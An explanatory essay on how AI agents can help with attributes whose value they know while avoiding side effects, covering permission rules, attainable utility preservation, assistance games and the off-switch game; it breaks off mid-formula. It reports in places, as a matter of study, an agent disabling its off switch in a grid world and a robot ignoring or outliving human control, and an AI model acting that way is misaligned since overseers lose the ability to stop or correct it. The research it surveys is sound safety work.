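# Can an agent help with what it understands without disturbing what it does not?

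## What selective helpfulness means and how it can fail

Selective helpfulness means trying to improve the aspects of the world whose value to a person is known, while leaving the rest alone. The idea applies to any agent (in artificial intelligence, anything that perceives and acts) that works for someone without fully knowing what that person wants. Most everyday delegation relies on some version of it. For example, a house-sitter waters the plants but does not rearrange the bookshelves. The policy seems to require very little knowledge, since the agent has to understand only its own job.

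A host asks a friend to buy the wine for a dinner. The friend has seen the host choose white over red but does not know what the host wants to eat, so he decides to buy a good white and stay out of the kitchen.

The evening can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the host is serving meat and wants red wine with it, but the friend brings white because he remembers an evening when there was fish. He has brought the wrong wine, although nothing he did could affect the food. Or suppose the host is planning fish, so white is right, but the wine and the food come out of the same budget. The friend buys an excellent bottle, just what the host would have chosen, but doesn't leave enough money for the fish.

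The meat dinner shows coupling through preferences, where how good a change in one attribute is depends on the level of another. The empty purse shows coupling through effects, where an action aimed at one thing also changes something else, either directly or by using up a resource that both need. A rule of staying out of the kitchen would have saved the fish, if we read it broadly enough to cover the food money. It would not have helped with the meat dinner, because the friend followed the rule in that case.

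Two choices can be coupled because a person's preference about one depends on the other. This is common enough to have its own literature. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way for software to record what a person prefers and under which conditions. In one example, a diner likes white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. When a main course is added to the example, the choice of soup depends on it, so the choice of wine depends on it indirectly. Another example, about evening dress, is harder for a helper. The wearer wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match in colour and a white shirt if they differ, so a helper who has seen only the jacket cannot yet tell which shirt is right.

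People rarely spell such conditions out. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife, while they were choosing a table, that a round one is better than a square one. He meant better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price. The preference the friend remembers, white wine over red, has the same kind of unstated condition, that everything else is as it was that evening.

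Either coupling can occur without the other. A host might like the same wine with every dish and still be unable to afford both the better bottle and the better fish. Knowing the host's taste in both then doesn't help the friend much, because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate rankings of two things do not determine which one to give up when the best of both is out of reach.

### The basic terms

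An attribute is one aspect of the world that a person may care about, such as which wine is on the table. It is known if the agent understands its value to the person, and unknown otherwise. The friend treats the wine as known and the food as unknown. An agent can observe an attribute and still not know its value. The friend might see a joint of beef on the counter but not know whether the host is looking forward to it or cooking it to please a guest. An agent can also be mistaken about what it knows. The friend treated the wine as known, but he had learned only the value of white wine served with fish.

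A utility function assigns a number to each complete state of affairs, with higher numbers for the states a person likes better. With two attributes, it is u(x, y), where x is the wine and y the food. The wine alone need not have a utility. A selective helper has to choose x while knowing little about how u changes with y.

When an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, the usual standard is expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced monetary value with utility, an internal quantity. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can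 be treated as maximising expected utility.

*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) retells an example from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A cook who is nearly certain that the egg is good will use the bowl, but with more doubt the saucer looks better, because a small chance of ruining five eggs outweighs the trouble of washing a saucer.

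A side effect is a change that an agent causes in an attribute its task did not require it to change. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. Side effects need not be bad, and Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. At the dinner, spending the fish money is a side effect, but bringing white wine to a meat dinner has no side effects, so an agent checking for them would find nothing wrong.

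An agent has a proxy objective when the goal it is given covers only some of the attributes the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

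Such a system is not yet a selective helper, because leaving diversity and well-being out of its objective does not ensure that it leaves them alone. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective about one aspect of the environment can amount to indifference about all the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The robot with the box, for example, may knock over the vase because its objective gives the vase no weight. Selective helpfulness therefore also requires a reason for the agent not to disturb what its objective omits, and a large part of the dispute is about where that reason should come from.

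### Three kinds of ignorance

The friend could be ignorant about the food in three ways. He might not know what is in the oven. He might know what is in the oven but not whether the host wants it. Or he might never have considered that the food has anything to do with buying wine.

The most familiar of these is ignorance of an attribute's state, which is the problem facing the cook with the sixth egg. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a machine example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. Better sensors would help with this kind of ignorance.

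An agent can notice or predict a side effect without knowing whether the person minds it. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that observes a scratch it has made on a wall but is not aware that the scratch is undesirable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study this kind of ignorance in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their simulated agent has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can, and the quickest path crosses a carpet. The agent can see that the carpet is clean and predict that crossing will dirty it, but it does not know whether the user minds. It can find out by asking.

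The boxes in the agent's other paths are a mixed case. The agent sees where each box is, but only the user knows whether the contents are fragile. The agent is unsure whether it may move a box partly because it lacks this ordinary fact about the world. It might find out by looking inside, without asking about the user's wishes.

The last kind of ignorance is not having the attribute in one's model at all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the model it plans with leaves that effect out. The rug's owner would see little difference between this and the carpet case. But the agent at the edge of the carpet could stop and ask, while the agent with the box can't ask about an effect that its model doesn't include.

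Philosophers call this unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this strict standard, a friend in the wine shop who hasn't thought of meat is unaware of it, even if he knows a lot about food and would see at once that it mattered if someone mentioned it. The standard is also practical, because knowledge he doesn't use in the decision doesn't help the host.

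Bradley and Drechsler make nearly the same distinctions for a person who is deciding on his or her own behalf. They separate doubt about the state of the world from doubt about how to value the consequences, and both of these from doubt about what the possible states are. The helper's case is slightly different because the friend's doubt about values concerns a fact about the host. It could therefore be treated as doubt about the world, like doubt about whether an egg is good. Bradley and Drechsler conclude that such conversions make the doubt more severe, meaning that the agent has a poorer basis for judging it. An agent has much less evidence for putting odds on a stranger's feelings about a carpet than a cook has for putting odds on an egg.

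### Three views and four questions

Researchers hold three views of how selective helpfulness will turn out. Zhang and colleagues would have the agent change only what the user has explicitly permitted it to change. When permission is missing, the agent should find another way to do the job or ask. Russell expects an agent that knows it is unsure of people's preferences to be cautious without a list of permissions. It will generally help in "minimally invasive" ways, to avoid changing attributes whose value it does not know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more pessimistic, arguing that partial help harms whatever the objective omits. Because resources are limited, an agent that keeps increasing some attributes will take resources from the others.

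Much of the disagreement depends on whether preferences about one attribute stay the same when the others change. If the host ranks wines the same way whatever the food, the friend can buy wine without considering the menu. Decision theorists have exact conditions, some stronger than others, for when preferences are independent in this way. A list of permissions works best if each permission holds regardless of the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some permissions don't. For example, a user might be happy for interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors stay closed, since otherwise the cat gets out. They set such cases aside for most of their analysis.

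Even where preferences separate perfectly, an agent may not be able to confine its effects, as the recommendation example shows. There the designers' overall utility is the sum of the four attributes, so more revenue is worth the same however the community is faring. The attributes compete only because the users' attention and the space on the screen are finite. How far the pessimistic view applies to other settings depends on how often resources are that limited, and on whether somebody can reserve some beforehand for what the agent does not understand.

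Whether an agent has left something alone depends on the baseline, the state of the world with which its effects are compared. Suppose the friend arrives with the wine, finds nobody in the kitchen and smells the roast starting to burn. If the baseline is the food as he found it, turning down the heat preserves it. But if the baseline is what would have happened had he done nothing, turning down the heat is interference, and leaving the food alone means letting it burn.

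The remaining question is whether the AI agents that people already use to edit files, send messages and buy things stay within what they understand. Arguments about ideal agents cannot answer it, because present systems learn much of their behaviour in training instead of following written rules. Researchers can count what they call collateral damage, such as records an agent deleted or emails it sent without the user's authority. It is harder to tell whether an agent registered any doubt before it overstepped. This also matters for Russell's view, because uncertainty can make an agent careful only if the agent represents it and acts on it.

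## The view that an agent should change only what it has permission to change

Under a rule of permission, the agent keeps a record of what the person has said it may change and treats everything else as forbidden, however harmless a change might look. Unlike Russell's view, which needs an agent that recognizes its own doubt, this rule works even for an agent that has no doubts.

### The case for forbidding by default

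The main advantage of this view is that the agent needs to know little. Take the utility function u(x, y) again, where x is the attributes the agent is working on and y is all the others. If the agent leaves y exactly as it was, any harm it does must come through x. To follow the rule, it only has to compare y before and after. It doesn't have to judge whether the host prefers fish to beef, or how likely that is. An agent that acts on its best estimate of a person's wishes will sometimes be wrong, and the rule removes that source of error for everything in y.

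Wrongly holding back is also usually easier to correct than wrongly acting. If the agent holds back from something the person would have welcomed, the person can say so and the agent can do it tomorrow, but if it breaks something, the correction comes too late. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a factory robot with a faulty objective. The designers can fix the objective once they see the robot misbehave, but that doesn't help much if it has already wrecked expensive equipment. Holding back can also do permanent damage, as when a roast burns because a visitor stays out of the kitchen, but most things in a house do not get worse if a visitor ignores them.

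Even when people give an agent no instructions, the current state of their surroundings is some evidence of what they want. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that assumes people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

The obvious objection is that such an agent will often be useless. Zhang and colleagues concede that there may be no plan that stays within the agent's permissions, or that such a plan may seem needlessly slow to the user. They think asking about everything would be unbearably tedious, so most of their work is about how an agent can follow the rule strictly and still get the permissions it needs with very few questions.

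### Free, locked and unknown

Zhang and colleagues use a factored Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Each state lists the values of separate attributes, such as where the agent is, which doors are open and whether the carpet is clean. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

The agent sorts the attributes into free, locked and unknown. It knows that it may change the free ones, such as its own position, and that it must never change the locked ones. The user considers every attribute either free or locked, but the agent does not know which applies to the unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong, so nothing the agent counts as free is locked for the user.

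Permission gives an agent less information than knowledge of what the user values. If an attribute is free, the agent may change it but doesn't know how the user would like it changed. A locked attribute might be a treasured vase or a box of old newspapers that the user can't be bothered to think about, and the agent treats both the same way.

Until it hears otherwise, the agent plans as if every unknown attribute were locked. Zhang and colleagues do this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which there are standard exact methods. The quantities to choose are x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The program makes the total reward, the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a), as large as possible under two constraints:

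- The visits must add up. The agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there from somewhere else.
- x(s, a) must be zero for every state s in which a locked or unknown attribute differs from its starting value.

The solution is the best policy that never enters a forbidden state, if one exists. A robot therefore may not open an unknown door, even if it would close the door a moment later, because it would pass through a state in which the door is open. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest a further category of "revertible" attributes, which the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end.

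In their navigation example, the quickest way to the switch is across the carpet. The robot's own position and the switch are free, since the robot can't do the job without changing them. The unknown attributes are the carpet, three boxes and three doors. To avoid the carpet, the robot can go in through a door that is already open, then either push the first box aside, push the second box aside, or walk around all the boxes. Whichever it does, it then has to open a second door to get to the switch.

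Every useful route either dirties the carpet or opens the second door, and the robot has permission for neither. The linear program therefore has no solution at first, and the robot must ask the user a question or stay in its corner.

### Which questions are worth asking

Seven unknown attributes give 128 possible combinations of answers, but most of the differences between them do not matter. The robot would never move the third box, whatever the user said about everything else, so asking about it would waste the user's time.

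Zhang and colleagues define a dominating policy as the best safe policy under some possible set of answers. An unknown attribute is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. Their algorithm finds these policies one at a time, starting by treating every unknown attribute as free to change. The best route then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. Next, the algorithm locks the carpet, and the best route moves the first box and opens the second door, so both are relevant. Locking the carpet and the first box makes the second box relevant too. When the carpet and both boxes are locked, the remaining route goes around them. The four relevant attributes allow 16 combinations of locks, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them because it has already found a policy that respects those locks or shown that none exists.

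The robot could now ask about all four, but suppose the user will answer only one query, about at most k attributes. Zhang and colleagues choose the query by minimax regret. A query's regret is the extra value the robot would have gained by asking a better one, which depends on the user's answers. For each possible query, the robot finds the answers that make this regret largest. It then asks the query whose largest regret is smallest.

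Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the four routes take the following times.

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 6 |
| Past the first box | First box, second door | 9 |
| Past the second box | Second box, second door | 10 |
| Around the boxes | Second door | 14 |

Suppose also that the user has already agreed to the second door, so the robot has a safe route of 14 steps, and that it may ask about one more thing. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but the first box was free. It then walks 14 steps when it could have walked 9, a regret of 5. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that this box is locked and the carpet was free. It then walks 14 steps when it could have walked 6, a regret of 8. So it should ask about the carpet. If it may ask about two things, it should ask about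 the carpet and the first box, which lowers the worst-case regret to 4.

The robot never has to estimate how likely the user is to mind a dirty carpet, which helps when it has no good basis for doing so. But it may use a question to guard against answers that anyone who knew the user would rule out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid. A robot had to go from the bottom left corner to a switch at the top right, moving up, right or diagonally up and to the right. In each of 1,500 trials, they scattered 10 clean carpets at random and left the robot unsure about all of them. Squares without a carpet carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, and carpets carried none, so the robot had a reason to walk on them. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe path.

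They compared their algorithm with five alternatives:

- a brute-force search through every query about relevant carpets
- a greedy method, Chain of Adversaries, which builds up a query by repeatedly adding whatever most reduces the current worst case
- random questions about relevant carpets
- random questions about any carpets
- no questions

The algorithm found a query as good as brute force did in every case, and was much faster than brute force as k grew. The greedy method often did as well when k was small but fell behind for larger queries. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, it hardly mattered how it chose. The largest advantage came with ten relevant carpets and four questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the user a fixed probability of saying yes, and their algorithm still did better than the greedy method except when that probability was close to 0 or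 1.

This is good evidence that a robot can choose its questions well, but it does not show how often a permitted plan exists, because the layout of the grid guaranteed one. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a later version in which the agent works out whether side effects are unavoidable and stops if they are. They point out that this does not suit a job that the user would rather have done with as little damage as possible than not done at all.

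Permissions that depend on one another, like those for the interior and exterior doors, are harder to handle because the agent can't put each door in one of three sets. It has to consider combinations of values, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states of the world. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying by adopting a stricter rule, for example always closing a door even if the user would sometimes let it stay open. This takes the robot a little longer but keeps the cat inside. Such simplifications are safe because the search for a good question is separate from the search for a safe plan. A poor one can lead the agent to ask a less useful question, but the linear program still rules out the same states.

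However, the guarantee depends on the list of attributes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its world, except that it doesn't know what the user permits. If the agent doesn't know that its box will dirty the rug, the program has no dirty-rug state to rule out, so the agent can ruin the rug while following the rule as well as it can.

### Protecting what nobody has listed

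Nobody could list every attribute of a real house or office. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) starts from the difficulty that designers can usually say what they want an agent to do but cannot list everything they want it not to do. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), needs no such list. It penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, even if nobody has those goals.

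The agent maximises an altered reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The designer adds n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and did its best at that goal from then on. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it did nothing at this step. The agent never actually pursues the auxiliary goals. It pays for the difference between the two quantities, and λ sets the price. (The comparison with doing nothing is a choice of baseline, and other choices give different behaviour.)

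Suppose a robot can push a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck, for a reward of 1, or push it aside for a reward of 0.5. Its one auxiliary goal is worth 20 if the robot waits, 8 if the crate is stuck and 19 if the crate is to one side. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is a tenth of the difference from waiting, or 1.2 for the first push and 0.1 for the second. Subtracting the penalties from the rewards leaves −0.2 for the first push and 0.4 for the second, so the robot prefers to push the crate aside, although nobody told it anything about crates.

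The penalty falls mostly on changes the agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reversible move can change the total reward the agent could attain. Suppose every auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts for 97% of the one before, the figure they used in their experiments. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the best total it can attain from each differs by at most 1, whatever the goal. The limit rises to about 8.7 if the way back takes ten steps, and the difference can be as much as 33 if there is no way back.

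Turner argues that a goal picked at random can help protect what a person cares about because damage tends to hinder many goals at once. Spilled paint hinders any goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders any goal that needs something the machine can make. The person's real goal is probably among those hindered, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a random goal will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even without knowing what it is. If how well the agent could achieve one goal were unrelated to how well it could achieve others, the designers would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled the person's, but five were enough in Turner's small grid worlds.

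The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's reason is that an agent about to be switched off can do very little for any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability. In one grid world, an agent rewarded for reaching a goal could disable its off switch first. The agent left the switch alone under the full method, but disabled it when only losses were penalised. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also penalises only negative changes. That is reasonable for protecting objects from damage, but Turner's result is a reason not to rely on it where people may need to stop the agent.

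The grid worlds had only dozens of states. For a larger test, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The games have billions of possible states, and an agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming near it. The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the green cells, and the experimenters measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

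The agent had one auxiliary goal. It first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. That number was the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal before it began training with the penalty. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the points alone.

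| Task | Side effects of AUP, as a share of PPO's | Reward of AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than PPO |
| Create grey cells, more green cells around | 63% | Lower than PPO |
| Create grey cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler rule, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the task of removing red cells and in the task with more green cells. But the agent earned less reward under this rule, and where new cells appeared at random it wandered about and usually scored nothing. The rule is similar to locking everything, and it works worst where the world keeps changing by itself. AUP let the agent move crates and put them back with little penalty.

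AUP's results are encouraging but not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, its standard settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects, a much smaller improvement than in the first comparison. Results varied with the levels that the experimenters happened to generate, and if they set λ too high, the agent stopped moving. Runs with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than runs with one, even though more goals should have protected more things. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They suspect that attainable values are strongly correlated across goals, so that one goal can stand in for many.

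AUP and the permission rule can give different results for the same act. In the navigation example, Zhang and colleagues would bar the robot from moving a box until the user agrees. AUP would penalize the move very little because the robot can push the box back, even though it may have broken what was inside. Whether AUP penalizes the robot for dirtying the carpet depends on whether the auxiliary goals distinguish clean carpets from dirty ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that methods of this kind assume the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to show the damage. So AUP removes the need to list forbidden changes, but the agent still has to be able to represent them.

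### Permission after 2025

Companies have since written the strict form of the rule into their instructions for AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of how its models should behave, requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" agreed with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. For a business trip to London, it might include flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000. The agent may not go beyond the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. Within it, the agent should still keep side effects small and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

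Unlike the rule of Zhang and colleagues, a scope covers a whole job, so the user does not have to approve each attribute separately and the agent has some discretion over details. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world. Some discretion is unavoidable because an agent that changed nothing without specific permission could not begin. Even generating text, OpenAI notes, may use up the user's time and money.

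OpenAI also argues against asking too often, because users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of confirming everything. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this in their 2018 work, which counts a question as a burden on the user but assumes the answer is reliable. If each further question makes the answers less careful, an agent that asks about everything may end up with permissions the user barely considered. This makes it more important to choose questions well, which is the purpose of minimax regret.

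People seem to decide what an agent may change case by case, rather than sorting things neatly into free and locked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they considered the type of permission an AI assistant requested, whether the request made sense for the task, and how easily they could reverse the result. Two of them were wary of requests that seemed unrelated to what they had asked for. One would be "very, very extremely careful" about installing drivers or changing system settings, and would probably do it without the agent. Some became more willing to grant permissions as they got to know a particular agent. A permission of this kind applies to an action in its context, so an agent that took it to mean that system settings are always free to change would assume more than the person meant.

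*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a way to keep permissions closer to what the person said, for agents that use websites with deceptive designs. Before each action, the agent predicts which commitments the action would create for the user, such as a subscription or the sharing of data. It then checks whether the user's request authorises each commitment, and must quote the words that grant each authorisation. This catches cases that a list of forbidden actions would miss. For example, if a box for a paid extra is already ticked, an agent that presses "Continue" without unticking it buys the extra. Zhang and colleagues' rule would also catch this if somebody had listed the purchase as an attribute, because the rule applies to the resulting state, regardless of who ticked the box.

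Under the permission view, looking also tends to count as harmless, so an agent in doubt can always gather information first. But the tests in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) include cases where reading something removes the option of changing it later, so a careful agent has to count some observations as side effects. Asking the user is safer, but an agent may not learn to do it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no trained version learned to ask when a request could refer to more than one contact.

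Other work on AUP considers worlds that the agent can only partly observe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures of this kind are confined to fairly simple environments because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a theoretical answer, a penalty that depends on how an action changes the agent's expectations about the auxiliary goals, given its beliefs about the hidden state. In the original formula, a large enough task reward could always outweigh the penalty. Nayebi prevents this for avoidable impacts by ranking the penalty above the task.

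Nayebi's ranking puts deference first, meaning that the agent waits for a human to approve the action. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy is always to wait. In this version, a method designed to avoid asking about everything asks every time, which brings back the worry that people will approve out of habit. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method with the opposite ranking, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost performance. They advise against using it where the side effects could be dangerous.

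Choosing λ has also been difficult, since a value that is too low permits damage and one that is too high stops the agent from working. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. They raise the penalty after bad outcomes and lower it after good ones. In their tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target they set.

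A more basic objection is that AUP protects the wrong party. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, it preserves the agent's own options. These often coincide with the person's, because a broken machine is useless to both. But suppose a household robot changes the lock on the front door and keeps the only key. The robot can still go wherever it could before, so it may incur almost no penalty, while the owner can't get in. To measure the owner's options instead, the robot would need a model of what the owner can do and might want to do, and the permission rule was attractive because it required no such model.

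## The view that uncertainty about preferences is enough to make an agent careful

Under a rule of permission, a robot stays off the carpet because nobody has said it may cross. Russell expects a robot to stay off, or stop and ask, simply because it does not know whether the owner minds. If he is right, people do not need to write the rule.

### Russell's argument

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine treats it as complete. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he uses the example of fetching coffee. Someone who asks for coffee would generally rather have it than not, but she does not want the machine to drain her bank account or cross a desert to get it. A machine that treats her request as a complete account of her preferences has no reason to avoid either and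 would never ask permission.

Russell instead proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines learn about them from human behaviour, in which he includes commands, inaction and the things people have made. He and his collaborators model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same payoffs but only the human knows what they are.

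Russell expects such a robot to check with its owner before doing something that might violate a preference it doesn't know about. It will let her switch it off, because she would do so only to prevent something she dislikes. It will avoid changing attributes of unknown value. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it will take "empowering" actions, which give her more options.

### A calculation

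Suppose a robot is clearing floor space in a study, and a stack of old newspapers is in the way. The robot knows that the space is worth 1 to the owner. Losing the newspapers is worth +3 to her if she has been meaning to get rid of them and −3 if she collects them. Doing nothing is worth 0. If we can add the two values, throwing out the newspapers is worth either 4 or −2 in total. If p is the probability that she collects them, the expected utility of throwing them out is 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p.

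| Probability that she collects them | Expected utility of throwing them out | Robot that maximises expected utility | Robot that plans for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | Throws them out | Leaves them |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | Leaves them | Leaves them |

At even odds, the possible gain and loss on the newspapers cancel out, and the first robot acts as if the newspapers did not exist. It would do the same if the stakes were +300 and −300, since the expected utility would still be +1. The robot leaves the newspapers alone only if it puts the probability that she collects them above two thirds. So uncertainty alone does not make this robot careful. It also needs either a belief that the change would probably be bad or an aversion to risk.

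Russell accepts that, mathematically, a robot that can never learn more about what someone wants can replace its uncertainty with an average and act as if the average were a known objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that maximising expected reward is not enough when the reward's variance is large, and recommends conservative behaviour or human review in safety-critical settings. But this recommendation does not follow from expected-reward maximisation and has to be added to it.

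### What asking adds

Russell answers that a robot can usually learn more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow the plan or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the plan only if it is good for her.

In the study, waiting is worth 2 at even odds. Half the time the owner says yes and gains 4, and otherwise nothing happens. Acting at once is worth only 1. If she probably collects newspapers (p = 0.8), waiting is worth 0.8, while leaving the newspapers without asking is worth 0. The robot should therefore ask in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

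Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

where U is the value of the plan to the human. The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. With stakes of +300 and −300 at even odds, it rises from 1 to 149.5. So greater uncertainty does make the robot more careful if it can ask.

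This caution lasts only while the penalty for interrupting the owner is small. At even odds, a penalty above 1 makes the robot go back to throwing out the newspapers. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that the robot should consider whether an observation or an answer is likely to settle the matter, and how easily it could reverse a mistake. An irreversible action may require more certainty than a reversible one.

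The owner's answer also has to be informative. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever the truth. At even odds, waiting is worth 2 − 3q, which is better than acting at once only if q is below a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a milder assumption, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but reach a similar conclusion. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If a robot is certain what a person wants, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might choose wrongly.

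Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove similar results for a robot that learns from choices a person has already made. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her reasoning is limited, the robot must represent its uncertainty about her preferences to stay under supervision, but representing that uncertainty is not sufficient.

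Rohin Shah's summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* discusses two objections about the robot's beliefs. Ryan Carey points out that a robot with mistaken beliefs about what people want may ignore the off switch, which people want for cases where everything else has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a robot will eventually learn all it can and then have nothing to gain from asking, so it will maximise the average across the remaining possibilities, as in the calculation.

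Rohin Shah replies that this is dangerous only if the robot's beliefs are wrong. By the time it has nothing left to learn, a robot with reasonable beliefs should know that people do not want to be killed. The book's answer is that the robot should never give any hypothesis zero probability, and should consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones fail to explain what people do. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation. On either reply, people's safety at this stage depends on the accuracy of the robot's beliefs, since asking no longer protects them.

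### How far a vague understanding goes

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has argued that an agent's beliefs about people's preferences do not have to be very accurate. He considers agents that try to serve a user's immediate, practical preferences. Even with a vague idea of what people are like, such an agent could tell that the user would not approve of being killed, and that killing her would not help with anything she is trying to do. Most roughly correct models of people would also lead an agent to ask the user what she wants and not to manipulate her. If so, her answers can correct the agent's remaining errors.

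In terms of the calculation, Christiano's point is that p is close to 1 for the worst acts under any reasonable model of people, so even a robot that maximises expected utility avoids them. This is a good reason to expect partial knowledge to prevent gross harm, as long as the robot foresees the results of its acts. Such knowledge helps much less with newspapers, which some owners treasure and others want to throw away.

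Christiano also says a drawback of these agents is that they have only as much foresight as their users. The agents can act wisely only if their users are roughly their intellectual equals. He hopes people's abilities will grow along with those of the AI systems helping them.

### Learning from how people have left things

The robot can learn something about the owner's preferences from the fact that ordinary household objects are still there. If she collects newspapers, the stack would certainly still be in the study. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it would still be there if she wanted to get rid of it. If the robot starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8, that she collects them. The second row of the table now applies, so the robot leaves the newspapers alone.

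*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. Russell cites the paper when he says that a robot will be minimally invasive, so this part of his case depends on a belief that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that a person called Alice has been acting in a room for some time before the robot arrives. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights θ, the algorithm predicts how Alice would have behaved. She chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better. The algorithm then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state the robot sees, s₀:

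p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

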